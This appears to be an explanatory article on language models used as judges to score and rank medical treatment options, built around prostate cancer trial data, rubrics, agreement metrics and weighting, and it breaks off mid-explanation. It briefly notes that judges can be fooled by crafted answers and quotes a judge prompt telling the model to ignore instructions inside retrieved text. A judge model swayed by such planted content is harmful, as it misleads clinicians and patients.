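# Language models as judges in high-stakes medical decisions: scoring and ranking options instead of choosing

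## What it means for a language model to judge options

Researchers call a language model a judge when they use it to score, compare or rank things. Most judges grade text that other models have written. A judge can also assess the options in a decision, which in medicine are treatments, tests and referrals. The model scores or ranks the options, and a person chooses among them.

Suppose a 62-year-old man has localised prostate cancer, meaning it has not spread beyond the gland. He can have surgery to remove the prostate, have radiotherapy, or put off treatment and have regular tests, which doctors call active surveillance. According to the charity Prostate Cancer UK, official English advice on a man like him is split. He is in the second-lowest of five risk groups. NICE, the national guideline body, recommends surveillance for the lowest group, but for his group it offers surveillance alongside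 surgery and radiotherapy. A separate health service programme recommends surveillance for both groups. His doctor gives a language model the three options and asks it to score them rather than pick one.

The model has good evidence to draw on from ProtecT, a British trial that randomly assigned 1,643 men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports deaths and cancer spread after a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues, 2023) reports what the men said about side effects.

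| Outcome, by the group each man was assigned to | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer (15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Spread to other parts of the body (15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Pads needed for urinary leakage (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Erections sufficient for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Faecal leakage (by year 12) | 6% | 6% | 12% |

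The differences in death rates could easily be due to chance. Monitoring has the worst results for cancer spread, surgery for urinary leakage and erections, and radiotherapy for bowel function. Hamdy and colleagues conclude that choosing a therapy means weighing trade-offs.

By the end of follow-up, 61% of the monitoring group had had surgery or radiotherapy, so the figures in that column reflect a good deal of later treatment. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (2026) points out that ProtecT monitored the men mainly with a blood test and lacked the MRI scans that inform surveillance now. A model that uses these figures to score surveillance is therefore scoring an older version of it.

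### The four steps of a decision

Someone has to list the options, and someone has to score them on each criterion, meaning each respect in which they differ, such as the risk of spread. Someone then has to weigh the scores against one another. Finally, someone has to make the final decision, which commits to one option for this particular patient.

The judge does the second step, scoring the options. In the prostate case, the doctor supplies the list, and any treatment she leaves out gets no score. If she forgets brachytherapy, which delivers radiation from inside the gland, the model will score the other three treatments without indicating that one is missing.

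She can take the criteria from NICE, whose guideline sets out the ProtecT results as topics to discuss with the patient: survival, disease progression, distant spread, urinary function, erections and bowel function. A score for continence depends on which time point is used. At six months, 19 in 100 men offered surgery had moderate to severe incontinence, compared with 4 in 100 offered surveillance. At six years, the figures were 13 and 8.

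It is easy to overlook the step of weighing the criteria against each other. If the doctor asks for a separate score on each criterion, she and the patient still have to do the weighing. If she asks for one overall score per treatment, or for the three treatments ranked from best to worst, the model has to do it, because ranking them requires deciding how much extra risk of spread is acceptable to avoid urinary leakage. Two men could read the same five rows and reasonably want different treatments. The doctor can keep control of this step by writing down a weight for each criterion, a number for how much it counts in the total. The total can then be calculated with ordinary arithmetic. Without written weights, the overall score still depends on weights that neither she nor the patient has seen.

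The fourth step stays with a person in the arrangement described here, for reasons that need an argument of their own.

### Three ways to ask

A judge can deliver its verdict in three formats. The sample outputs below are invented.

In pointwise scoring the judge sees one item at a time and gives it a score: *Active surveillance, bowel function: 9 out of 10.*

In pairwise comparison it sees two items and names the better one: *Surveillance or surgery for this patient: surveillance.*

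In listwise ranking it sees all the items at once and puts them in order: *1. Surveillance. 2. Radiotherapy. 3. Surgery.*

With three treatments, the number of model calls hardly matters. Pointwise scoring takes three calls and listwise ranking takes one. Pairwise comparison takes three, or six if the doctor runs each pair in both orders so that neither option benefits from being listed first. With ten options, pairwise comparison takes 45 calls, or 90 if each pair is run in both orders.

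The formats also fail in different ways. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier work in which pairwise judges agreed better with people but were more biased towards superficial traits such as length and tone, while pointwise judges were more vulnerable to answers designed to fool them. Pointwise scores also tie often. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, it gave both the same score 60% of the time, but called a tie on 4% when asked directly which was better. Among pairs with tied scores where the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so the model could often detect differences that its scores didn't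 show.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the method, that converting judgments between the three formats is not always reliable. Scores can be sorted into a list, and a list can be read as a set of pairs, but a judge may give one item a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer surveillance to surgery, surgery to radiotherapy, and radiotherapy to surveillance, which gives the doctor no consistent ranking.

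### From chatbots to clinics

The method developed as a way to evaluate chatbots. By 2023 developers had models that could answer open-ended questions, but no cheap way to grade answers when there was no single right one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published the first systematic study of the practice, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, though others were trying it at the same time. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 85% of the time, and the graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

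These numbers led to a large literature, and two other findings in the study are relevant to treatments. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was far stronger. Three defensible treatments for one cancer seem closer to the evenly matched case. Also, when human graders who had disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its verdict, they were willing to switch in 34% of cases. The study dealt with helpfulness and largely neglected safety, as the researchers acknowledge.

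Language models were first used as judges in medicine to check clinical summaries and answers to medical questions that models had written, because doctors were too slow and too expensive to check them all. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) describes how general-purpose designs came to be applied to hospital text. These designs include prompting the judge with a rubric (a written list of criteria with scoring instructions) and polling a jury of several smaller models. In one project the paper describes, a judge took 22 seconds to grade each summary of patient records on a nine-part rubric, while physicians took about ten minutes. By February 2026 there were enough such studies for *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) to review 134 of them.

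### How to measure agreement

Nearly all of these studies test the judge by comparing it with human experts, and the simplest measure is the share of cases on which the two agree. A useless judge can score high on this measure. If clinicians have found 90 of 100 answers acceptable, a judge that labels every answer "acceptable", regardless of its content, agrees with them on 90% of the answers.

Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

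kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the sum, across labels, of the clinicians' rate of using each label times the judge's rate. The clinicians use "acceptable" 90% of the time and the lazy judge uses it 100% of the time, which gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The judge never uses "unacceptable", so that label adds 0.1 × 0 = 0. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so the numerator of kappa, observed minus chance agreement, is zero, and so is kappa.

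A judge that does read the answers might catch 8 of the 10 bad ones and wrongly reject 2 good ones. It would agree with the clinicians on 96 answers out of 100, and with chance agreement at 0.82, its kappa would be 0.78. The two judges differ by only six points in raw agreement, but kappa separates them much more clearly. Li, Li and colleagues cite a study of patient-education dialogues and discharge summaries that also found a gap between the two measures, with raw agreement of 0.80 and kappa of 0.59.

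Kappa suits labels. For orderings, researchers use rank correlation, commonly Spearman's or Kendall's, which ranges from 1 when the judge and the expert rank the items identically to −1 when their orders are reversed. For scores, mean absolute error gives the average distance between the judge's number and the expert's. Genovese and colleagues describe a team that reduced this error from 1.20 to 0.62 points on a 0–3 scale by adding examples, and then scoring guidelines, to the judge's prompt.

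A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it scores every treatment exactly two points lower than the doctors do, it has a perfect rank correlation and a mean absolute error of 2. This doesn't matter if the doctor using it reads only the ranking, but it misleads her if she takes a 5 to mean that the treatment is mediocre.

A judge cannot do well on any of the measures just by giving the same scores each time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

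### Judging text and ranking options

Suppose another model writes the man a letter recommending surgery. A judge can grade the letter on whether the leakage figures are right, whether it leaves out a serious side effect, and whether a frightened patient could follow it. An equally good letter could recommend surveillance, and if both earned 9 out of 10, he could not use the grades to choose between the treatments.

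The literature often conflates these two jobs, partly because both are called LLM-as-a-judge. In healthcare the name usually means the first, and Li, Li and colleagues define it as evaluating another system's output. Even among the 54 studies they classify as clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care), only 8 deal with treatment.

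*CoMMa* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second job. It took 93 cases from tumour boards, the meetings where specialists settle a cancer patient's plan, and had a system rank the management options for each patient. It then checked whether the system's top option was the one with the most support among physicians, and how many of 276 pairs of options the system had put in the physicians' order. The system trains small networks on top of a language model, which is quite different from prompting a judge with a rubric, but the task is the same one the prostate doctor set.

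A language model's success at grading text should be some evidence that it can judge medical options. Spotting a wrong leakage figure in a letter is much the same task as scoring surgery on leakage, and the ProtecT trial can serve as the answer key for both. The skill carries over well to single, measured criteria, but less well as the task moves towards an overall ranking, because the best order of treatments, unlike the accuracy of a figure, depends on the patient. Physician consensus is the usual substitute for an answer key, but it mixes what doctors know about the treatments with what they assume patients want.

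A ranking also depends much more on the details of the case. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies and found none that assessed whether judges take account of the patient's context, such as other illnesses, current medicines and earlier treatment. This gap is tolerable when checking a letter for readability but serious when ranking options, since a heart condition could move surgery from first place to last. In 42 of the 49 studies, the judge mainly scored one output at a time, so they provide little evidence about how well it chooses between alternatives.

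Pooling scores across prompts can also make a judge look better at comparing options than it is. Landesberg measured this effect on chatbot answers, comparing GPT-5's scores with reference scores for 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The correlation across all the answers was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but it fell to 0.27 when he subtracted each prompt's average to leave only the differences between answers to the same prompt. The answer GPT-5 scored highest was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Choosing that answer gave 21% of the improvement in quality over random choice that always choosing the best answer would have given. Most of the apparent agreement came from differences between prompts, because some drew poor answers from every model and others drew good ones, and both sets of scores reflected this.

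Patients differ in the same way. A judge could score every option low for the very ill and high for the fairly well, and its scores could correlate well with doctors' scores across a hundred cases even if it were close to guessing how to order three treatments for one patient. The figure of 0.27 can't be assumed to hold in medicine, because it comes from chat and from one model, although Landesberg saw the same pattern with judges from other families. But pooling cases can hide poor ranking within them for any judge. The remedy is to compute agreement within each case and then average across cases, as *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) does with its accuracy scores and rank correlations. In a test for the prostate doctor, clinicians would rank the same three treatments for each of many patients, and the judge would earn credit only for matching their order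 within each patient.

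## Scoring each option against written criteria

Pointwise scoring is the simplest way to get a judge to rank treatments for a patient. The doctor fixes the list of options, removes any that are dangerous for the patient, and gives the judge the patient's record, the evidence and a rubric. The judge scores each option on each criterion, with a reason for each score, so three treatments and three criteria give nine scores. A formula then combines each option's scores to rank the options. A mistake at an early step carries through to the ranking, where it is hard to spot.

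### Listing the options and striking some out

A treatment missing from the list cannot be ranked first, and a model that drafts the list can leave treatments out, as a doctor can. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (2025) tested teams of language-model agents on patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers compared each plan with sets of options from a reference answer and counted the actions that the model matched, missed or got wrong. They also recorded whether the plan contained the whole preferred set. That last check matters most for a ranking, because a patient may need the one sensible treatment that the list leaves out.

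Starting from a closed list of options, such as the treatments in a guideline, keeps out invented ones. The doctor still has to add any options the guideline leaves out because it is too old or too general.

A fixed rule should then remove contraindicated options, meaning those that would be dangerous for this particular patient. A low safety score is not enough to exclude them, because high scores on other criteria can outweigh it in a weighted total. Suppose safety is a fourth criterion with a weight of 0.2, and the other three have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. A treatment that would probably kill the patient scores 0 for safety and 9, 9 and 8 for the rest. Its total is 7.0, higher than the 6.0 for a safe treatment that scores 6 on everything.

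Rules can only be applied to facts that someone has found. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects 611 cases from recordings of tumour boards on YouTube. In one case, a specialist proposed irradiating a man's prostate bed a second time, then withdrew the proposal when the radiation oncologist pointed out that the man had already received 71.8 gray, a large dose. The board settled on surveillance. A rule about earlier radiation could have flagged the option at the start if the dose was in the record. A rule can also be too broad and exclude a usable treatment, so the output should list each option the rules excluded and the reason.

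### The patient's record and the evidence

Missing information makes human graders less reliable too. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied how physicians graded chatbot replies to health questions. When the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians would disagree were about two and a half times as high. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Gaps of this kind explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but they are among the few causes a doctor can do something about.

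The prompt also needs to include the evidence. Li, Ge and colleagues put real questions from the meetings to nine models and had a judge flag any claim that neither the case file nor the specialist's real answer supported. For the best model, the judge flagged 11.8% of answers overall, 23.5% of those that discussed published evidence and 31.5% of those that suggested a clinical trial. Some of the flagged claims may be true, since a model can correctly cite a trial that the specialist never mentioned. Still, the prostate doctor would do better to paste in the ProtecT results than to rely on the model to reproduce them.

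A record can also contain information the judge should not see. Li, Ge and colleagues removed everything the board could not have known when it decided. They also removed reports that a plan was already under way, because a note that a drug has been started reveals the decision. In a clinic, a line such as "listed for surgery in March" would also reveal it. The judge might then score surgery highly because the doctor's colleague had already chosen it, and the doctor would mistake the score for a second opinion.

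### Writing the rubric

"Good functional outcome" is a poor criterion because it leaves the judge to define both "good" and "function". A better one specifies a measurement and ties points on the scale to values. The doctor could write: *moderate to severe urinary incontinence at six years; 10 if no men have it, 0 if 20 in 100 do, and in proportion between.* On the NICE figures, surgery (13 in 100) would get 3.5 and surveillance (8 in 100) would get 6. She could calculate those scores without a language model, so the judge is useful only if it can adjust those rates for this man, who may already leak or may have had pelvic surgery.

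Published medical rubrics mostly use statements that are either met or not, rather than scales. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model drafted such statements under fixed rules. Each statement must have a yes or no answer and cite real values from the record, so that it requires a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL rather than just a mention of creatinine. For safety-critical decisions, one statement must check that a dangerous recommendation is absent.

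Even a carefully written criterion can be ambiguous. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had Chinese clinicians write 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 cases. Some criteria listed examples after "such as", and a strict judge might require all of them, so the researchers added an instruction that covering some is enough.

#### HealthBench

OpenAI built the best-known medical rubric, HealthBench, in 2025. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Each criterion has positive points if it describes something a good reply would do, and negative points if it describes a fault. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

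In an invented rubric for the letter recommending surgery, correct leakage figures earn 8 points, mentioning surveillance earns 5, plain language earns 2, and promising a cure loses 9. The maximum is 15. A letter with correct figures in plain language that never mentions surveillance scores 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. If it also promises a cure, it scores 1 ÷ 15, or 0.07. Negative points let one serious fault outweigh several strengths, although a letter with that fault could still score well if the rubric rewarded enough other strengths.

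OpenAI's grader is GPT-4.1, which judges each criterion in a separate request. OpenAI checked it against 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a given reply met a given criterion, and measured agreement with macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the grader is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met". Like kappa, it gives a low score to a grader that labels every item the same way. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which average to a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

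GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers in Google's AI search summaries, repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 replies and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians measured against one another. The grader therefore matches a physician about as well as another physician does. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which limits how closely any grader can agree with them.

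However, the check covers only 34 "consensus" criteria that apply across many conversations, while most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation. These conversation-specific criteria made up 85% of the set used in *Does the Citation Matter?*, and the grader may behave differently on them. *MeditronFO* replaced GPT-4.1 with a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, whose macro-F1 of 0.698 was nearly as good. The new grader gave scores 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria but was more lenient on the conversation-specific ones, so no single correction could make the two graders' scores match.

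Clearer wording would help only a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more over criteria that called for a value judgment, but the wording and length of the text together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. After they accounted for which physician was grading and which criterion applied, 82% of the variation in verdicts remained, tied to the particular case. A hospital should still write precise criteria, since they take little effort to write, but it can't expect them to resolve disagreements about borderline patients.

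#### The newer benchmarks

OpenAI followed HealthBench in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which uses conversations clinicians had with ChatGPT. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a set of teaching slides on the benchmark, describes how OpenAI and its physicians selected 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. One physician wrote the conversation and its rubric, a second reviewed them, and a third stage resolved anything still unclear. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader is the more capable GPT-5.4.

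OpenAI also added a penalty for length, because a long reply can meet more criteria just by including more material. Each 500 characters beyond the first 2,000 lowers the score by 1.47 points out of 100, so a 4,000-character reply loses 5.9 points. Rubrics for treatments have a similar weakness, because the judge has more to credit when an option's description is long and well documented.

Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on this benchmark, and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The score of 43.7 does not mean that the physicians' answers were mostly bad, because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, about a third of them from physicians trying to make the model fail. Rubric totals allow comparisons between things scored on the same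 rubric, but neither the physicians' 43.7 nor a treatment's 6.6 is a pass mark.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark for mental health conversations, which the company built with more than 80 licensed specialists and released in September 2026. All three benchmarks grade what a chatbot writes, so a hospital that used the format to score treatments would have to check its grader again.

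### Prompting for a score and a reason

Li, Ge and colleagues publish the full prompts for their judge, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and these show what a working rubric looks like on a five-point scale. One prompt compares a model's answer with what the specialist said in the meeting:

| Score | Meaning (condensed) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong, contradictory, unresponsive or potentially harmful |
| 2 | A little correct information, with a major error or omission |
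| 3 | Right general direction, but an important condition, reason or doubt is lost |
| 4 | Same core meaning, with minor omissions or harmless extra detail |
| 5 | Recommendation, reasons, conditions and certainty all preserved |

Along with the score, the judge gives two yes-or-no flags, one for critical errors and one for unsupported claims, so a dangerous answer can be identified even if it scores a respectable 3. The prompt tells the judge to take facts about the patient from the case summary and slides, and not to mark an answer wrong merely because it departs from a specialist who contradicted those sources. The judge must also treat all the supplied text as data and ignore any instructions inside it, which is sensible because the pipeline retrieves documents from the web. The judge is not told which model wrote the answer.

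Another prompt has the judge score a proposed plan separately on drug or radiation therapy, surgery, next steps and clinical trials. If the real board made no decision on one of these, the judge enters −1 and the software leaves that item out of the average. The judge needs a similar way to mark a criterion as not applicable when it scores treatments. Otherwise, a judge that has to score surveillance for "recovery from anaesthesia" must invent a number, which then counts toward the treatment's score.

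The design would be better if the output format didn't list the score before the reason. A language model writes from left to right, so if it follows that order, the score is already fixed when it starts writing the reason. The reason may still help a doctor find a mistake, but it didn't produce the score. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues put the explanation before the verdict.

Li, Ge and colleagues leave comparing their judge with clinicians to future work. Their three medical experts checked the reference answers and case summaries, but not the judge's scores. The prompts depend on a record of what a real board decided, which a doctor with a new patient doesn't have. The doctor can reuse the defined scale points and the flags, but her judge has to compare each treatment with evidence instead of a reference answer.

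Defining the points on the scale is also the first step in preventing scores from bunching at the top and producing ties like those Landesberg found. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges inflated their scores when rating documents' relevance to a search. The judges were accurate when they stated a clear preference, and most of the inflation came from their failure to separate good from acceptable. Three treatments that a guideline already endorses are all likely to get an 8 or a 9.

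### Getting a number out of the model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. When it reaches the score, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software can draw one token at random according to those probabilities, average several draws, or calculate the score from the probabilities directly.

Suppose a judge scores two treatments from 1 to 5 on preserved function, with these invented probabilities:

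| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4.30 |
| Radiotherapy | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 3.75 |

If the software takes the most likely token, both treatments get a 4 and the difference disappears. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason why a judge's scores contradict its direct comparisons. If the software draws one token for each treatment, surveillance scores higher 53.5% of the time, the two tie 35% of the time, and radiotherapy scores higher in the remaining 11.5%. The doctor would see one of these outcomes without knowing that the others were possible.

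Averaging reduces the error slowly. The mean of ten draws for surveillance would typically differ from 4.30 by about 0.2, and halving that error takes forty draws. Averaging also requires some randomness, because at a temperature of 0, the setting in the OpenTumorBoard judge, the model always outputs its most likely token and repeated runs give much the same answer.

The expected value gets to the same place in one run. As *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) sets out, the software multiplies each possible score *k* by its probability *p(k)* and adds up the results:

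expected score = Σ *k* × *p(k)*

For surveillance, the weighted average is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.40 = 4.30. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) used this method to score companies' climate disclosures and found that it separated the climate leaders from the rest better than single draws did.

Yes-or-no criteria work in the same way. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.72, "no" has 0.18 and other tokens have the rest, the score is 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.8. If the software kept only the more likely answer, criteria scoring 0.95 and 0.55 would both be recorded as "yes".

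The method has two practical problems. First, *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a model may write 3.8 as three tokens, so the probability of the first "3" also covers 3.1 and 3.9. Single-digit scores avoid this, and their expected value can still be a decimal. Second, a judge that reasons before scoring may write other digits first, such as the 2 in "step 2", which could be mistaken for the score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies judges that rate images as well as text, takes the first digit after the label "Score:". A check of 300 outputs by hand found no errors.

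When a model reasons before scoring, the probabilities it gives each score depend on that reasoning. The reasoning in a second run might focus on a different side effect and lead to different probabilities. The doctor can average the expected values from several runs, which accounts for variation in both the reasoning and the final score.

None of this guarantees that the score is right. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, some judges reversed their preference when the researchers swapped the order of two documents. In about 75% of those cases, the judge's confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders. The spread of the probabilities measures the model's confidence, which can be high even when the score is wrong.

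### Adding up the scores

The last step multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the products. *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (2025) gives the formula for option *i*, where *a* is the score on criterion *j* and *w* is that criterion's weight:

total for option *i* = Σ *w(j)* × *a(i, j)*

Here are invented scores out of 10 for the three treatments, with totals under two sets of weights. The weights are for cancer control, preserved function and freedom from follow-up, in that order.

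| | Cancer control | Preserved function | Freedom from follow-up | Total at 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total at 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 9 | 3 | 7 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Radiotherapy | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Surveillance | 7 | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

The change in weights reverses the order, although the scores stay the same. Whoever sets the weights therefore makes part of the choice. The question of whose values the weights should express is one reason to leave the final decision to a person.

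All three treatments tie at 6.8 when the weights are 0.5 for cancer control, 0.3 for function and 0.2 for follow-up. If the follow-up weight stays fixed, surgery leads when cancer control is weighted slightly more, and surveillance leads when it is weighted slightly less. Few patients could say whether cancer control deserves 0.45 or 0.55. The doctor would learn more from knowing where the ranking changes than from any single total, because she can ask the man whether he values cancer control more or less than that.

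Radiotherapy can never outscore both surgery and surveillance in this example. Each of its scores is exactly halfway between theirs, so its total is too, whatever the weights. A man who wants a compromise might reasonably prefer it, but a weighted sum doesn't reward balance. The doctor should look at the nine scores as well as the three totals.

The written weights can also be misleading, because a criterion's influence on the result depends on how widely its scores vary. In the first set, cancer control has three times the weight of function, but its scores run only from 7 to 9, while those for function run from 3 to 9. The difference between best and worst is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points for cancer control and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points for function, so the two count equally in practice. A judge that bunches its scores on one criterion reduces that criterion's influence, and stretching the scale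 to cover the real range of outcomes restores it.

The number of criteria devoted to an outcome also affects how much that outcome counts. If the doctor replaces "preserved function" with separate criteria for urinary, erectile and bowel function and gives every criterion the same weight, function counts three times as much relative to cancer control as it did before.

Designers often set weights with little discussion. Li, Ge and colleagues trained a model using a four-part rubric, with weights of 1.00 for therapy, 1.25 for surgery, 1.15 for next steps and 2.00 for clinical trials. When a case involves all four, the trial decision makes up 37% of the score and therapy 19%. The appendix lists the weights without explaining them. That may be harmless when training a model, but in a clinic a programmer would have decided how much a trial place is worth to a patient.

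Some systems let the model set the weights. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompts tell a model to name three to five criteria, weight them, score the options and select the best, so the model makes every judgment in the resulting table. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a paper on hospital management, warns that weights from language models are inconsistent and that there is no outside reference to check them against.

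### Scoring compared with asking the model to pick

All this work is justified only if it gives better results than a one-line prompt asking for the best treatment. The clearest evidence for a structured procedure comes from long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models choosing in a single pass did worse as the number of options grew. With 160 options, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points when the researchers split the list into groups or repeated the choice with the options in different orders. The gain was similar on general questions and on hospital data. Asking the model to reason step by step also raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell substantially as the lists grew. In all these methods, the model still chooses an option instead of scoring each one, and the problem hardly arises with only three treatments.

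Some evidence supports splitting a judgment into criteria. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on weighted rubric criteria did substantially better on HealthBench than models trained on overall ratings. However, HealthBench also uses weighted criteria, so the test favoured models trained that way.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model learned from hospital records to propose the treatments that clinicians had given for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A second model, trained on whether patients survived, scored the proposals and chose among them. The estimated outcomes were better than those for the language model alone or for the clinicians. These estimates come from past records, and no patient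 received treatment on the system's advice. Unlike a judge working from a rubric, the scorer had also learned from patient outcomes.

An advantage of pointwise scoring is that the judge sees each treatment alone, so adding brachytherapy to the list cannot change the score for surgery. If the model sees the whole list, the addition might change that score. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test for this, in which the model sees options A, B and C, then A, B and D, to check whether its preference between A and B flips. A hospital could run the same test on its own cases in an afternoon.

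Scoring each treatment separately also has a drawback, because the scale can shift between calls. A 7 for surgery may not mean the same as a 7 for radiotherapy. *From Weights to Words* (2026) includes a prompt that scores one option on one criterion from 0 to 5, but its deployed system uses pairwise comparisons because of this drift. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also found large inconsistencies between models' direct choices between offers and the values they had given each item separately. People are inconsistent in this way too, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either answer is worthless. If surgery has the higher total but the judge prefers surveillance when it sees the two together, the doctor has good reason to distrust both verdicts and go back to the individual scores.

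## Turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking

When a judge's scores and comparisons disagree, the doctor could drop the scores and use only the comparisons. She then has to turn the pairwise results into a ranking. She can do this by eye for three treatments if the judge's answers are consistent, but she needs a statistical model if there are thirty options or the answers change from run to run.

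### Why ask which is better

A judge whose scores are inaccurate can still rank answers fairly well. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed 480 chatbot answers scored by a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, using labels from a larger model, GPT-5, as the reference. The small model gave 61% of the answers exactly 0.85 out of 1, and its scores correlated only weakly with the reference (0.39). Sood then paired the answers and looked only at which one scored higher. When the scores differed, the higher-scoring answer was the better one 73.6% of the time.

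Those verdicts still came from separate scores. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tests direct comparison, with two judges assessing six candidate replies in each of 300 situations. The judges agreed on the better of two replies 74.6% of the time when they scored each reply separately, and 87.7% when they compared the two directly in both orders. Separate scoring needed about seven calls per reply to match the reliability that comparison reached with 1.6. Comparisons also matched the majority of human rankers more often, 73% of the time against 63–69% for separate scores. The gain depends on the criterion. On general quality, the judges' separate scores already agreed much better, so comparison had less to add.

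Sood points out that pairwise comparisons don't show how much better the winning option is, and that they can't replace an absolute safety threshold. A ranking also always puts some option first, even if the patient is too frail for every treatment on the list, and the output won't show that the top treatment would do him more harm than good. The doctor can add "no treatment" to the list, which at least shows whether the judge ranks any treatment above it. To learn whether the top option is good enough, she still needs the fixed safety rules and the scores on separate criteria.

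### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual tool for combining comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option *i* a strength, *s(i)*, and predicts how often the judge will prefer it to option *j*:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s(i)* ÷ (*s(i)* + *s(j)*)

An option with twice the strength of another should win two-thirds of their comparisons. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so strengths of 4, 2 and 1 mean the same as 40, 20 and 10.

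Suppose the judge compares each pair of treatments 30 times, 15 in each order, at a temperature high enough for its answers to vary. These results are invented:

| Comparison | Result | Prediction from strengths of 4 (A), 2 (B) and 1 (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance (A) v radiotherapy (B) | 20–10 | 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.67, or 20 of 30 |
| Radiotherapy (B) v surgery (C) | 20–10 | 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 0.67, or 20 of 30 |
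| Surveillance (A) v surgery (C) | 24–6 | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80, or 24 of 30 |

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, names two procedures, one that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929 and a faster variant from 2023. Zermelo's procedure starts with equal strengths and repeats one update:

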